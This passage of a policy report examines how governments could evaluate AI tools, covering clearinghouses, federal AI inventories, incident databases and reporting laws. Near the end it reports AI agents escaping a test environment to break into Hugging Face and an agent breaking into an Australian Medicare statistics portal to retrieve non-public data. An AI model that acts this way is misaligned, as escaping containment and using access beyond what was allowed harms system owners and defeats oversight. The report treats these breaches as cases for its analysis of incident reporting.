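Northern found that the clearinghouse had been losing users for years, though her chapter does not include visitor numbers. She says users left because its most comprehensive products can take up to three years, its website is hard to navigate, and it tries to serve teachers, researchers, vendors and parents at once. Researchers also have little incentive to repeat one another's studies, so few programmes collect enough evidence for a high grade. Perhaps most important, many people now ask AI systems and search engines their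 questions about evidence.

Her main recommendation is that the clearinghouse concentrate on practice guides and related tools. The people she consulted said repeatedly that these were its most useful work. It would stop its ad hoc reviews of individual studies and programmes. Staff would instead use AI to summarise the findings on a topic once enough had accumulated, and then decide which studies deserved a full review. She also wants the clearinghouse to publish its data in a form other software can read, so a district shopping for educational software could see a product's rating on the purchasing site.

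The practice guides may be popular because they are easy to use rather than because the evidence for them is strong. Hess makes this complaint in *Meet the Three Teachers Who Use the “What Works Clearinghouse”*, a satirical column mocking the clearinghouse. He points out that two of the three recommendations in the guide to teaching algebra had only "minimal evidence", and that none of the five in a 2019 guide to classroom technology had strong evidence. Hess is an opinion writer, but the grades he quotes are the clearinghouse's own.

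Northern's plan also conflicts with what districts wanted in GAO's 2010 survey, where most of those that had visited the site wanted more reviews of particular programmes. A district cannot learn from a guide to teaching algebra whether the algebra software it is about to buy works. Northern's purchasing sites would need product ratings to display, but under her plan the clearinghouse would produce few new ones. Several experts had already warned The 74 that less support for the clearinghouse could leave districts ill-equipped to choose among products.

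Independent reviews become, if anything, more valuable as people turn to AI systems for information. If nobody publishes them, a chatbot asked about a reading programme will find mostly the supplier's own pages. Fewer visits to a clearinghouse's website would therefore not prove that its reviews had become less useful.

In April, Bassok, Jackson and Kurlaender (2026) responded to Northern in *Rebuilding IES to amplify the impact of education research on student outcomes*. They accept her call for more responsive research but warn against treating it as a reason to start from scratch. They argue that, as demand for rapid answers grows, the government has to keep funding rigorous, independent and publicly available research, because school leaders need it to tell an effective product from a well-marketed one. They also want more studies of what programmes cost and how to run them. The three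 have led an association of education researchers, many of whom depend on federal grants, so they have an interest in the outcome. They do not specifically defend the review of single studies. Still, the distinction between effective and well-marketed products matters at least as much for AI tools, where most of the available figures come from suppliers.

The department thanked Northern but did not commit to her recommendations, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026). The research grants the department announced in August follow some of her ideas, with fewer topics and "hubs" to combine the results. Northern told Sawchuk and Lieberman that the reorganisation had not yet reached some of the institute's other functions.

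### Living reviews and AI

Before the cuts, the institute was considering living reviews as another way to address slow reviews. A living review is a synthesis of evidence that its authors update at short, fixed intervals as new studies appear, instead of starting again every few years. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and a partner organisation spent a year with the institute's staff working out how the clearinghouse could produce them. The federation's *Getting ‘What Works’ in Education into the Hands of Teachers and Students* reports that they judged this feasible for a large federal agency. By the time it was published, the government had dismissed most of the staff who would have done the work.

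Living reviews depend on doing the routine work cheaply. Software searches journals and databases for new papers, and staff rewrite the review only when something changes the conclusion or adds a good deal to it. Buckley and colleagues adapt their scheme from a living review that had updated its searches 30 times but the review itself only three times. This pattern is reasonable for AI tools, because someone should look for new trials every month, but in most months the search will not change a grade.

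Buckley and colleagues want to take this further, starting with Blueprints, the clearinghouse for youth programmes. In the first part of their plan, large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) would search for studies and extract the details that staff now copy into tables by hand, such as the setting, sample and effect size. Researchers would check the extracted details, and staff and the advisory board would still judge how far to trust each study.

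In the second part, a chatbot would answer users' questions from the Blueprints database and other vetted sources. At present users can only tick filters that staff have chosen. The chatbot could prompt users to describe their town's needs, suggest programmes and explain why another clearinghouse rates one of them differently. Such an explanation would have helped the head teacher who found three different ratings for the same reading scheme. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that models can produce false statements and reproduce biases in the studies they draw on. They propose a record of every input and output, outside review boards and human checks.

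The plan is a framework, with no reported test. How much a clearinghouse could save depends on two kinds of screening error: passing ineligible studies, which adds reading, and missing eligible ones, which can bias the evidence. Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, 50 of which describe eligible studies, and a model catches 95% of the eligible ones while wrongly passing 5% of the rest. Staff would read about 295 abstracts instead of 5,000 and miss two or three studies. That would be worthwhile if the misses were random. But if the model tends to miss short agency reports that don't look like journal articles, it would exclude the documents most likely to contain null results.

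If a model extracts 20 details from each study with 99% accuracy on each, about 18% of studies will have at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. At 95% accuracy, the share is 64%. Many mistakes would be harmless, but a misread standard error changes how much weight a study gets in the average. A person or a second system would therefore need to check the numbers the grade depends on.

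Clearinghouses are unusually well placed to measure this themselves. The What Works Clearinghouse posts data from its past study reviews, so its staff could run a model on the same studies and count the disagreements. Reviews not yet published would make a better test, since a model may have seen the public ones in training. A fair test would compare the model with a second trained reviewer, because people make mistakes too, which is why clearinghouses pay for two reviewers.

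### How fast a review of an AI tool has to be

AI could greatly shorten searching and data extraction, but a three-year review also includes waiting for studies and debating what they show. An AI clearinghouse would have to shorten those stages too, because its reviews must be shorter than the product's life.

Suppose a supplier sells one version of a note-writing tool for 18 months. A probation service starts a trial on the day that version is released, runs it for four months and spends two more writing it up. If the clearinghouse reviews the trial in six weeks, buyers have ten and a half months to use the grade while the version is still on sale. A six-month review leaves them six months, and a year-long review leaves them none. On the three-year timetable, the grade would appear two years after the supplier had replaced the version.

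Northern's advice to wait until evidence accumulates would therefore be wrong for most AI products, even if it suits reading schemes. A tool that changes every 18 months may never have more than one or two decent trials of the same version, so the clearinghouse would have to review single studies quickly and mark the grades as provisional. Some grades would be wrong, and how many errors are acceptable depends on what the tool does. An agency can cancel a monthly licence for a poor note-writing tool, but a tool that helps decide benefit claims could do serious harm before anyone noticed, which would justify waiting for a slower review or a second trial.

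The clearinghouse could also do part of the review before the trial ends. If reviewers approved the comparison group, the measures and the sample size at the start, they would later need to check only who dropped out and what the results were. Abt was to give evaluators similar help under the contract that lasted 26 days.

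## What governments already record about their AI systems

Reviewers can approve a trial's design at the start only if they know the trial is starting. A clearinghouse would therefore need a list of deployments, and one of the largest is the US federal government's AI use case inventory. An executive order of December 2020 required agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) designs the reporting form and publishes the combined results.

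### Who reports, and what they can leave out

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the rules for the latest edition of the federal inventory of AI use cases. Every federal agency must report except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A use case is a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to do its work. Agencies list projects in development, pilots, systems in operation and systems they have recently retired, whether they built them or bought them. They can omit AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research, but they should include any other case they are unsure about.

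An agency that uses no AI must tell OMB and post a notice on its website, which lets readers distinguish an agency with nothing to report from one that has not reported. OMB lets agencies withhold information that the law protects, but not to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or administrative error. The British Home Office, which kept its evaluation of asylum tools private, faced no such rule about its results. However, the American rule covers only the information that OMB requests.

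OMB makes one large exception to individual reporting, for 20 common uses of commercial software such as drafting documents, writing code, summarising long reports and transcribing virtual meetings. An agency declares each of these once, however many of its offices do it, and gives no further details unless the use is high-impact. OMB reasonably argues that listing every instance would be impracticable. But most agencies share these uses, so one agency's results would help the largest number of others. A federal agency that bought the probation service's note-writing tool for its online meetings could probably report it in a single line.

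Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said that more than three-quarters of the biggest agencies had given at least one major AI chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

### What the form asks

An entry can have up to 32 fields. The first 23 may apply to any use case. They cover the system's name, owner and stage of development, the problem it is meant to solve, its outputs, its start date and its supplier. Others deal with personal data, security approval, the data used to train or evaluate the model, and whether the code is public. One free-text field is for the "expected benefits and positive outcomes".

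The other nine fields concern risk and apply only to high-impact systems in full operation. A system is high-impact if its output is the principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies state whether they tested the system before using it, assessed its impact, had it independently reviewed, and set up monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe and an appeal process. They also describe the possible impacts and any consultation with users and the public. Most answers are multiple choice, so an agency whose tests found errors in 20% of cases could give the same answer about testing as one whose tests found errors in 1%.

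None of the form's 32 fields is for a measured outcome. An agency can volunteer a figure in the box for expected benefits, but readers could not tell whether it was a forecast, a supplier's estimate or a trial result. The form also omits most of the other information a buyer would need from an outcome record.

| What a buyer needs to know | What the 2025 form asks |
|---|---|
| What changed | Expected benefits |
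| Compared with what | Nothing |
| For whom | Whether the model uses demographic data as an input |
| At what cost | Nothing |
| Which model version | Supplier's name and start date |
| Who checked the output | Whether operators are trained (high-impact systems only) |

The inventories have no field for why an agency retired a system, and the agency may drop the entry the year after it reports the retirement. According to FedScoop, about 9% of the 2025 entries were retired, which is roughly 325 systems. Some presumably failed, others may have been replaced by better products, and a few may have worked well until they lost funding, but a buyer can't tell which from the entry.

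Agencies may retire an AI system for reasons unrelated to its performance. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 25 entries that mention Claude, Anthropic's AI model. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. If the next inventory lists those uses as retired, a reader could easily mistake the effect of one political decision for 25 separate judgments about the product.

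### Counting the entries

The combined 2025 inventory, which OMB last updated on 14 April 2026, has 3,611 use cases, 445 of them high-impact. Government Executive reports that the total was 105% higher than in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%. The percentages differ because they are based on different totals for 2024.

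Government Executive compares the 2025 total of 3,611 use cases with 1,757, which appears to be an early count for 2024. Agencies' submissions were due on 16 December 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) gives a total of more than 1,700 for the end of that year. OMB then added updates as they arrived, and by 23 January 2025 its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 2,133 use cases from 41 agencies. The 2025 total is 69% higher than this later count, which is the better baseline because it is more complete.

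Sources also differ on how many agencies the 2025 edition covers. Government Executive reports that 56 agencies made submissions, while Brookings counts 41 that documented use cases. The other 15 may have declared only common commercial uses, or no AI at all, but neither publication explains the gap.

Brookings also found that nine agencies reported use cases for the first time in 2025. If the total number of reporting agencies was 41 in both years, about nine others must have stopped reporting. One of them is probably the US Agency for International Development, which listed 137 uses in 2024 before the government dismantled it in 2025. When an agency closes, there may be nobody left to report what happened to its systems.

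Even the 69% increase overstates how fast AI use grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much. The agency had begun to include research projects after OMB changed the reporting requirements and commented on its 2024 submission. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%, and some of that may also come from better reporting. The Department of Energy's entries rose from 79 to 340, and its earlier totals had risen and fallen as the department reconsidered what counted as research.

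A clearinghouse could still use the inventory as a starting point. Government Executive found 102 use cases that relied on a version of Microsoft's Copilot. If even a few of the agencies reporting them had measured what Copilot changed, the others could have learned from the results. The inventory gives a reviewer a list of people to contact, but the reviewer would have to ask each of them for results.

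### Missing and altered answers

Agencies don't always provide the information they are asked for. Brookings found that entries for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required risk information. More than half of all entries had no details about the system's developer. Agencies report on themselves, and some offices are unsure what to include or how much detail to give. The inventory also excludes AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency.

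Tracking a system from one year to the next is difficult too. OMB requires a permanent identifier for each use case, but some agencies do not keep one, so Brookings had to match entries by agency and name. It matched just over 1,000 of the 2,133 use cases in the 2024 edition. Some of the rest will have ended or been renamed. Without a reliable identifier, a clearinghouse couldn't tell whether an old trial and a new entry concern the same system.

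The high-impact label is also open to interpretation. In 2024, agencies had to flag systems that controlled or significantly influenced a decision affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed the requirement to systems that are the principal basis for such a decision. Of the flagged entries that Brookings could match, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for the decision.

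Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this test makes little technical sense, because AI usually informs a person who makes the decision. She thinks it confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. Her objection is a good one, because an official who approves nine out of ten of a system's recommendations could honestly say that she made every decision, although the system had shaped nearly all of them. Auditors have also questioned agencies' labels. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to classify its high-impact uses better.

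An agency's entries can also become less informative. Friedler noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs described its precautions in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. The department, which has 215 of the 445 high-impact systems, may still be taking the same precautions, but outsiders can no longer check.

### A repository without a duty to fill it

OMB planned to collect some lessons in an online repository separate from the inventory, which was never meant to hold them. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum that OMB's director signed on 3 April 2025, gave the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, 200 days to build the repository. It was due on 20 October 2025, during a government shutdown. Only executive branch agencies would be able to use it.

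Agencies "should contribute" tools, resources and good practices. Vought's examples include standard contract clauses, ways to write monitoring and evaluation into a contract, and the prices agencies have negotiated for common AI systems. The prices would fill one of the gaps in the inventory. The examples do not include monitoring results, so an agency could contribute everything on the list without disclosing whether its system worked.

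GAO, the congressional audit office, examined whether agencies were ready to contribute to the repository. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. Auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials in charge. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, including GSA, which was responsible for the repository. Officials said their policies did not require it, and the auditors confirmed this by reading the policies.

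One of the 13 systems was SoKat, which the Department of Veterans Affairs bought to search veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts and alert crisis staff. Officials decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its extra cost, and retired it in January 2023 before it went into regular use. That comparison would be useful to a buyer, but the officials did not write down what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI projects for preventing suicide. Under today's inventory rules, a system like SoKat would appear once as retired, with no reason given.

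The other case concerns a system that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Staff found that the model had difficulty telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They passed these comments to the supplier but kept no record of them. FEMA then continued with the supplier for another 12 months, so colleagues using the same contract after a disaster elsewhere might not have known about either problem. In February 2026 officials told GAO that they had retired the system.

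FEMA also could not share the model's outputs with state and federal partners, because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it signed the contract. Officials who want to share results may therefore need the supplier's permission. Another FEMA project, which used AI to help communities write disaster plans, relied on an existing contract to save time. That contract did not let officials require the supplier to test the system after the purchase.

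By early 2026 agencies had retired three of the 13 systems: SoKat and the two at FEMA. GAO chose its cases for variety, so three in 13 isn't an estimate of how often governments abandon AI systems. The cases suggest that an auditor who looks closely at a handful of purchases will find some retirements worth recording.

GAO also found one agency producing the kind of evidence a repository could hold. GSA runs USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to several companies' chatbots, and runs the same tests on leading models over time. Officials use the results to decide whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. The tests do not show whether staff work better with the models, but they do track versions, which the inventory doesn't.

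Officials at all four agencies GAO reviewed said they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI, and that lessons from other federal buyers would help, which is some evidence of demand for shared lessons. All four agencies accepted the recommendation to require staff to collect lessons and submit them to the repository. Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. GAO listed all four recommendations as open until it could confirm what the agencies had done.

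In July, after the audit, *GSA wants other agencies to borrow what's working on tech* (Konkel, 2026) reported that GSA was inviting staff from across government to see approaches that had succeeded inside the agency. A showcase of successes has the same weakness as Britain's AI Knowledge Hub. In October, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that standard contract language for AI would take effect on the 19th. This answers one request GAO had heard from officials, who wanted vetted contract terms. Only executive branch staff can open the repository, so it is hard to judge from outside how much it contains.

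### Registers elsewhere

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about people or deal directly with the public. The Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, the same month the American inventory reached 2,133. The American definition is much broader, so the ratio is misleading, but government policy already required British departments to follow the standard.

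The British form is better in one respect. Departments describe the process the tool replaced and the alternatives they considered, so a reader can at least learn what to compare the tool with. But the benefits they describe are still mostly the ones they expect.

The country's Evaluation Registry comes closer to recording outcomes. The government's Evaluation Task Force runs it, and departments use it to list evaluations of all kinds of policy, including unfinished ones. An AI pilot appears only if somebody evaluates it and the department enters the evaluation. A clearinghouse that matched the registry with the transparency records could show which tools in those records had a finished evaluation, which had one under way and which had none.

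The European Union's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems. Suppliers register their products, and public bodies register their use of them, with summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection assessments. Entries for policing and migration go into a non-public section. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many public sector cases until as late as December 2027. The entries will describe a system's risks and safeguards but not measure its benefits.

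A register can be run from outside government. In Chile, GobLab, a research group at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, compiles a public repository of the algorithms that public bodies use. The researchers can include systems that an agency would rather not mention, and a minister can't close the site by cancelling a contract. But they depend on what they can find or persuade agencies to tell them, and they can't get results from an agency that never measured any.

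American local governments share information voluntarily through the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023. Members share policies, contract terms and a fact sheet on which suppliers describe how their systems work and perform, so a small city does not have to write its own documents. However, the performance figures come from suppliers, and members do not have to report what happened after they bought a product.

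### What made agencies report

The American record suggests that clear instructions lead agencies to report more. Congress made the inventory a legal requirement at the end of 2022, but Brookings counted only 21 agencies with entries in 2023. The number reached 41 in the 2024 edition, after OMB issued detailed instructions and set a December deadline. Agencies were also using more AI by then, so the instructions don't explain the whole increase. NASA is a clearer example, because its entries rose more than twentyfold while its use of AI changed little. A clear form and comments on the previous year's answers evidently made a large difference there.

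OMB also issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. One continued the inventory, which was backed by a law, a form, a deadline and a public website. The other set up the repository and said only that agencies should contribute. Dozens of agencies filed inventories, while the four that GAO audited did not even collect the lessons they were supposed to share. This comparison can't separate the effects of the law, the form and the deadline. But officials blamed the lack of a requirement, and a clearinghouse that relied on voluntary contributions would probably receive very little.

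Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact AI systems into line with minimum risk practices or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice if the agency published a summary of the reasons. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline. Some entries gained detail, but others lost the high-impact label, so the minimum practices were no longer required for those systems.

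Publicity seems to have had less effect. Journalists and researchers examine the inventory closely each year, and their attention prompted NASA to explain its numbers. But the Department of Veterans Affairs still published less detail than before, and most high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about risk.

Agencies would probably evade a duty to report outcomes in the same ways. If only systems in full operation had to report results, agencies could keep a disappointing system in "pilot" indefinitely, and nearly 60% of the 2025 entries whose stage is known were already pilots or projects at an earlier stage. If OMB exempted common commercial uses again, agencies would not have to report on the chatbots and note-writing tools they use most.

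## What incident databases can and cannot show

An incident database can show the head of a probation service how note-writing tools fail, which an AI register cannot. It is much harder to learn which tool fails more often, because the number of failures recorded for each tool also depends on how failures reach the database.

### How a failure becomes an entry

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a failure must pass to enter an incident database. Suppose the note-writing tool attributes a threat to the wrong person in the room. An officer has to notice the mistake and realise that the software made it. Somebody has to write it down, and the record has to reach a person willing to report it outside the service. The database's editors or software then have to pick up the report, and it has to fit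 their definition of an incident. If 70% of mistakes passed each filter, about 12% would end up in the database. If half passed each filter, fewer than 2% would.

Some failures are easier to miss than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an English-speaking customer can go viral within hours. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, which the lender might replace before anyone identifies the problem. Many failures in public services are probably of this less visible kind. For example, a transcription tool that makes slightly worse notes about people with strong accents is unlikely to make the news.

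### Databases built from the news

Two of the best-known public collections rely mainly on press reports. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, covers alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit a report, and the database's editors decide what to include. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that aviation's reporting systems inspired the database and that its intended users are product managers, risk officers and engineers. Its newest entry in mid-November 2026 was number 1828.

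The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that had about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026, more than ten times as many. Software gathers news articles, and an AI model sorts the events they report. The monitor covers incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. For example, the model labelled the funding of AI-enabled weapons a hazard although nobody had yet been hurt. A third collection, AIAAIC, also covers controversies such as misleading marketing. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

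Even within one database, entries are not comparable, because each adds one to the total regardless of how much harm occurred. One recent entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, and injured nobody. Another concerns a Taiwanese romance scam in which a gang allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

Coverage is also uneven. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents came from the United States and 5.9% from China. It also found that people classify incidents by hand, so their judgements can differ, and that some published examples might not count as incidents under a stricter definition. It recommends auditing the databases regularly, which seems a minimum for any collection that officials might use to compare products.

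Public bodies would find little about their own tools. The same study lists the deployers named most often in the AI Incident Database. Apart from a group marked "unknown", all of them are companies, led by Tesla. Deepfakes made up 179 of the 346 cases logged in 2025, according to a Cybernews count reported by TechRound. These entries can still help a buyer, because a single well-documented failure shows that such a failure is possible and what to test for. The total is also a minimum count of reported incidents.

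### Counts without denominators

Suppose tool A has written 10 million notes and tool B 100,000, and an incident database holds 40 reports of serious errors in A's notes and four in B's. A has ten times as many reports, but B's rate is ten times higher, at 40 reports per million notes compared with four for A. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, even though B has only four reports, because the plausible range is about 11 to 102 reports per million notes for B and about three to five for A.

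The comparison can reverse again if users of the two tools report errors at different rates. Suppose the agencies that bought B check every note against the recording and report half of the serious errors, while officers using A skim the notes and report one in a hundred. Dividing each tool's reports by the share of errors reported gives 4,000 serious errors for A and eight for B.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Which looks worse |
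|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 4 | A |
| Notes written | 10 million | 100,000 | |
| Reports per million notes | 4 | 40 | B |
| Share of serious errors reported | 1% | 50% | |
| Serious errors per million notes | 400 | 80 | A |

With these counts, A is the worse tool if B's users are more than ten times as likely to report an error as A's users. Ranking tools by reports per use would therefore penalise agencies that report errors diligently.

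An AI register can help with the denominator, but it usually lists systems without usage figures. Suppliers have those figures in their logs, and a contract could require them to share them. The reporting rate is harder to estimate. Suppose officers at a probation service write 180,000 notes a year and report nine serious errors. The service could check 1,000 randomly chosen notes against the recordings. If it found five serious errors, that would suggest about 900 a year, so officers would be reporting roughly 1% of them. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 300 to 2,100, but even 300 is far more than nine.

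The same problem affects trends. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), a rise of 37%. AI systems may have become more harmful, people may have used them more, or journalists and editors may have recorded more of the harm. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of news about AI is a poor measure of its use.

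Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately and comparing how fast each grows. If people report the same share of incidents in both years, that share cancels out, so the trend can be right even when both totals are far too low. The method fails when reporting habits change, as they would after a scandal or a new law.

They tried the method on conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database, they counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from a few composite entries, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. They concluded that the data could not support a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

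### What the law requires

Legal duties to report incidents could replace press reports with reports from the people who run the systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools used in policing and public services, must report them to national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, confirms that the EU has adopted the delay to its high-risk rules, so national authorities have presumably received few if any reports under them.

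| Law | Who reports | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | "Without undue delay" | Already |
| EU, high-risk systems | Mainly providers | Depends on severity | High-risk rules start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| California | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Already |
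| New York and Illinois | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |

Legal definitions of a reportable AI incident are narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) point out that it caused none of the harms the Act lists: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.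 In the United States, Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the states' definition.

The reports may also stay out of public view. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's two kinds of report go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure. Those state laws apply to only a few developers, so they would not cover an error by the probation service's tool. A clearinghouse would therefore need its own source of reports or a legal right to see the ones regulators receive.

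### The Medicare portal

One breach in 2026 shows how long a government can take to learn of a failure that affects it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

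OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the team emailed Services Australia at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived, about three months after the breach. The longest part of that time passed before OpenAI had identified the breach.

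A deadline can shorten only some of these delays. California's 15 days, counted from 12 August, would have brought the report forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour limit would have brought it forward by almost four. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, or the nine days the news took to pass through the Australian government. Californian law would have required a report only if the breach met its definition, and that report would have gone to officials in California. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when it was detected, when the manufacturer realised it was reportable, and when it was reported. An incident database that kept all four dates could show whether a company was slow to notice a failure or to report it.

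The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In November the government announced it would make reporting compulsory and create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans "significant penalties".

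Services Australia had not bought or deployed the agent, so a register of the agency's own AI systems would not have listed it. An outcomes clearinghouse would not have covered the breach either, which is one reason to keep a separate incident database.

### Forty years of medical device reports

Medical devices show what a reporting duty achieves over a longer period. American manufacturers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA since the 1980s. The first rules did not cover hospitals, and in 1986 the congressional audit office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, with the more serious problems less likely to reach it. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

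The FDA receives well over a million medical device reports a year and publishes them in a database called MAUDE, but many are late or incomplete. Everhart and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2025, examined about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within the 30 days allowed and 9% more than six months after learning of the event. Another 15% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time. A patient, a hospital and a manufacturer can also each report the same event, which inflates the count, and many reports do not establish whether the device caused the harm. The FDA warns users not to calculate or compare rates from the database.

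Exemptions also kept reports out of public view. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the FDA had let some manufacturers file summaries that did not appear in the public database. In 2016, the public could see 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 were in the hidden files. A surgeon who checked the public database would have had no reason to suspect the difference. The FDA ended the exemptions in 2019 and released the older reports. The exemptions had reduced the work of processing large numbers of similar reports. The American AI inventory similarly lets agencies declare common uses of commercial software in a single line.

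### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has a mandatory reporting system for accidents and a voluntary one for the far more numerous mistakes that end safely. The voluntary system grew out of a December 1974 crash in which a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

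The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to receive the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all file reports. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the reporter for details, then remove identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name. The anonymous version can go into a public database.

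The FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation another way, it will generally waive the fine or suspension as long as the person broke the rule unintentionally, reported it to NASA within ten days, and has had no recent violations. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report quickly and describe exactly what happened.

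NASA has received around two million aviation safety reports. It sends alerts to the FAA, airports and manufacturers, who have corrected confusing charts, signs and procedures in response. It also publishes a monthly bulletin so that people who file reports can see that someone reads them. Early research on the reports drew attention to how often crews and controllers misunderstood one another, which helped shape communication training. It is difficult to say how much safer this has made flying, because aircraft, radar and training improved over the same years. NASA warns that the reports cannot show how common a problem is, because filing them is voluntary.

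Pilots report incidents mainly because the recipient cannot punish them, their names are removed, prompt reporting protects their licences, and filing takes little effort. The European AI rules offer much less. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that protection does not reduce any penalty for the incident itself.

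### Would publishing failures make agencies less candid?

An official who expects to read about her mistake in a newspaper may not record it. Suppliers might threaten legal action, and ministers might ask who approved the purchase. If publication makes people report less, a fully public database could contain less information than a confidential one. The pilots' wariness of the FAA suggests that this risk is real, and it also applies to companies. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and a heavy penalty for what such a search finds would give the next company a reason not to search.

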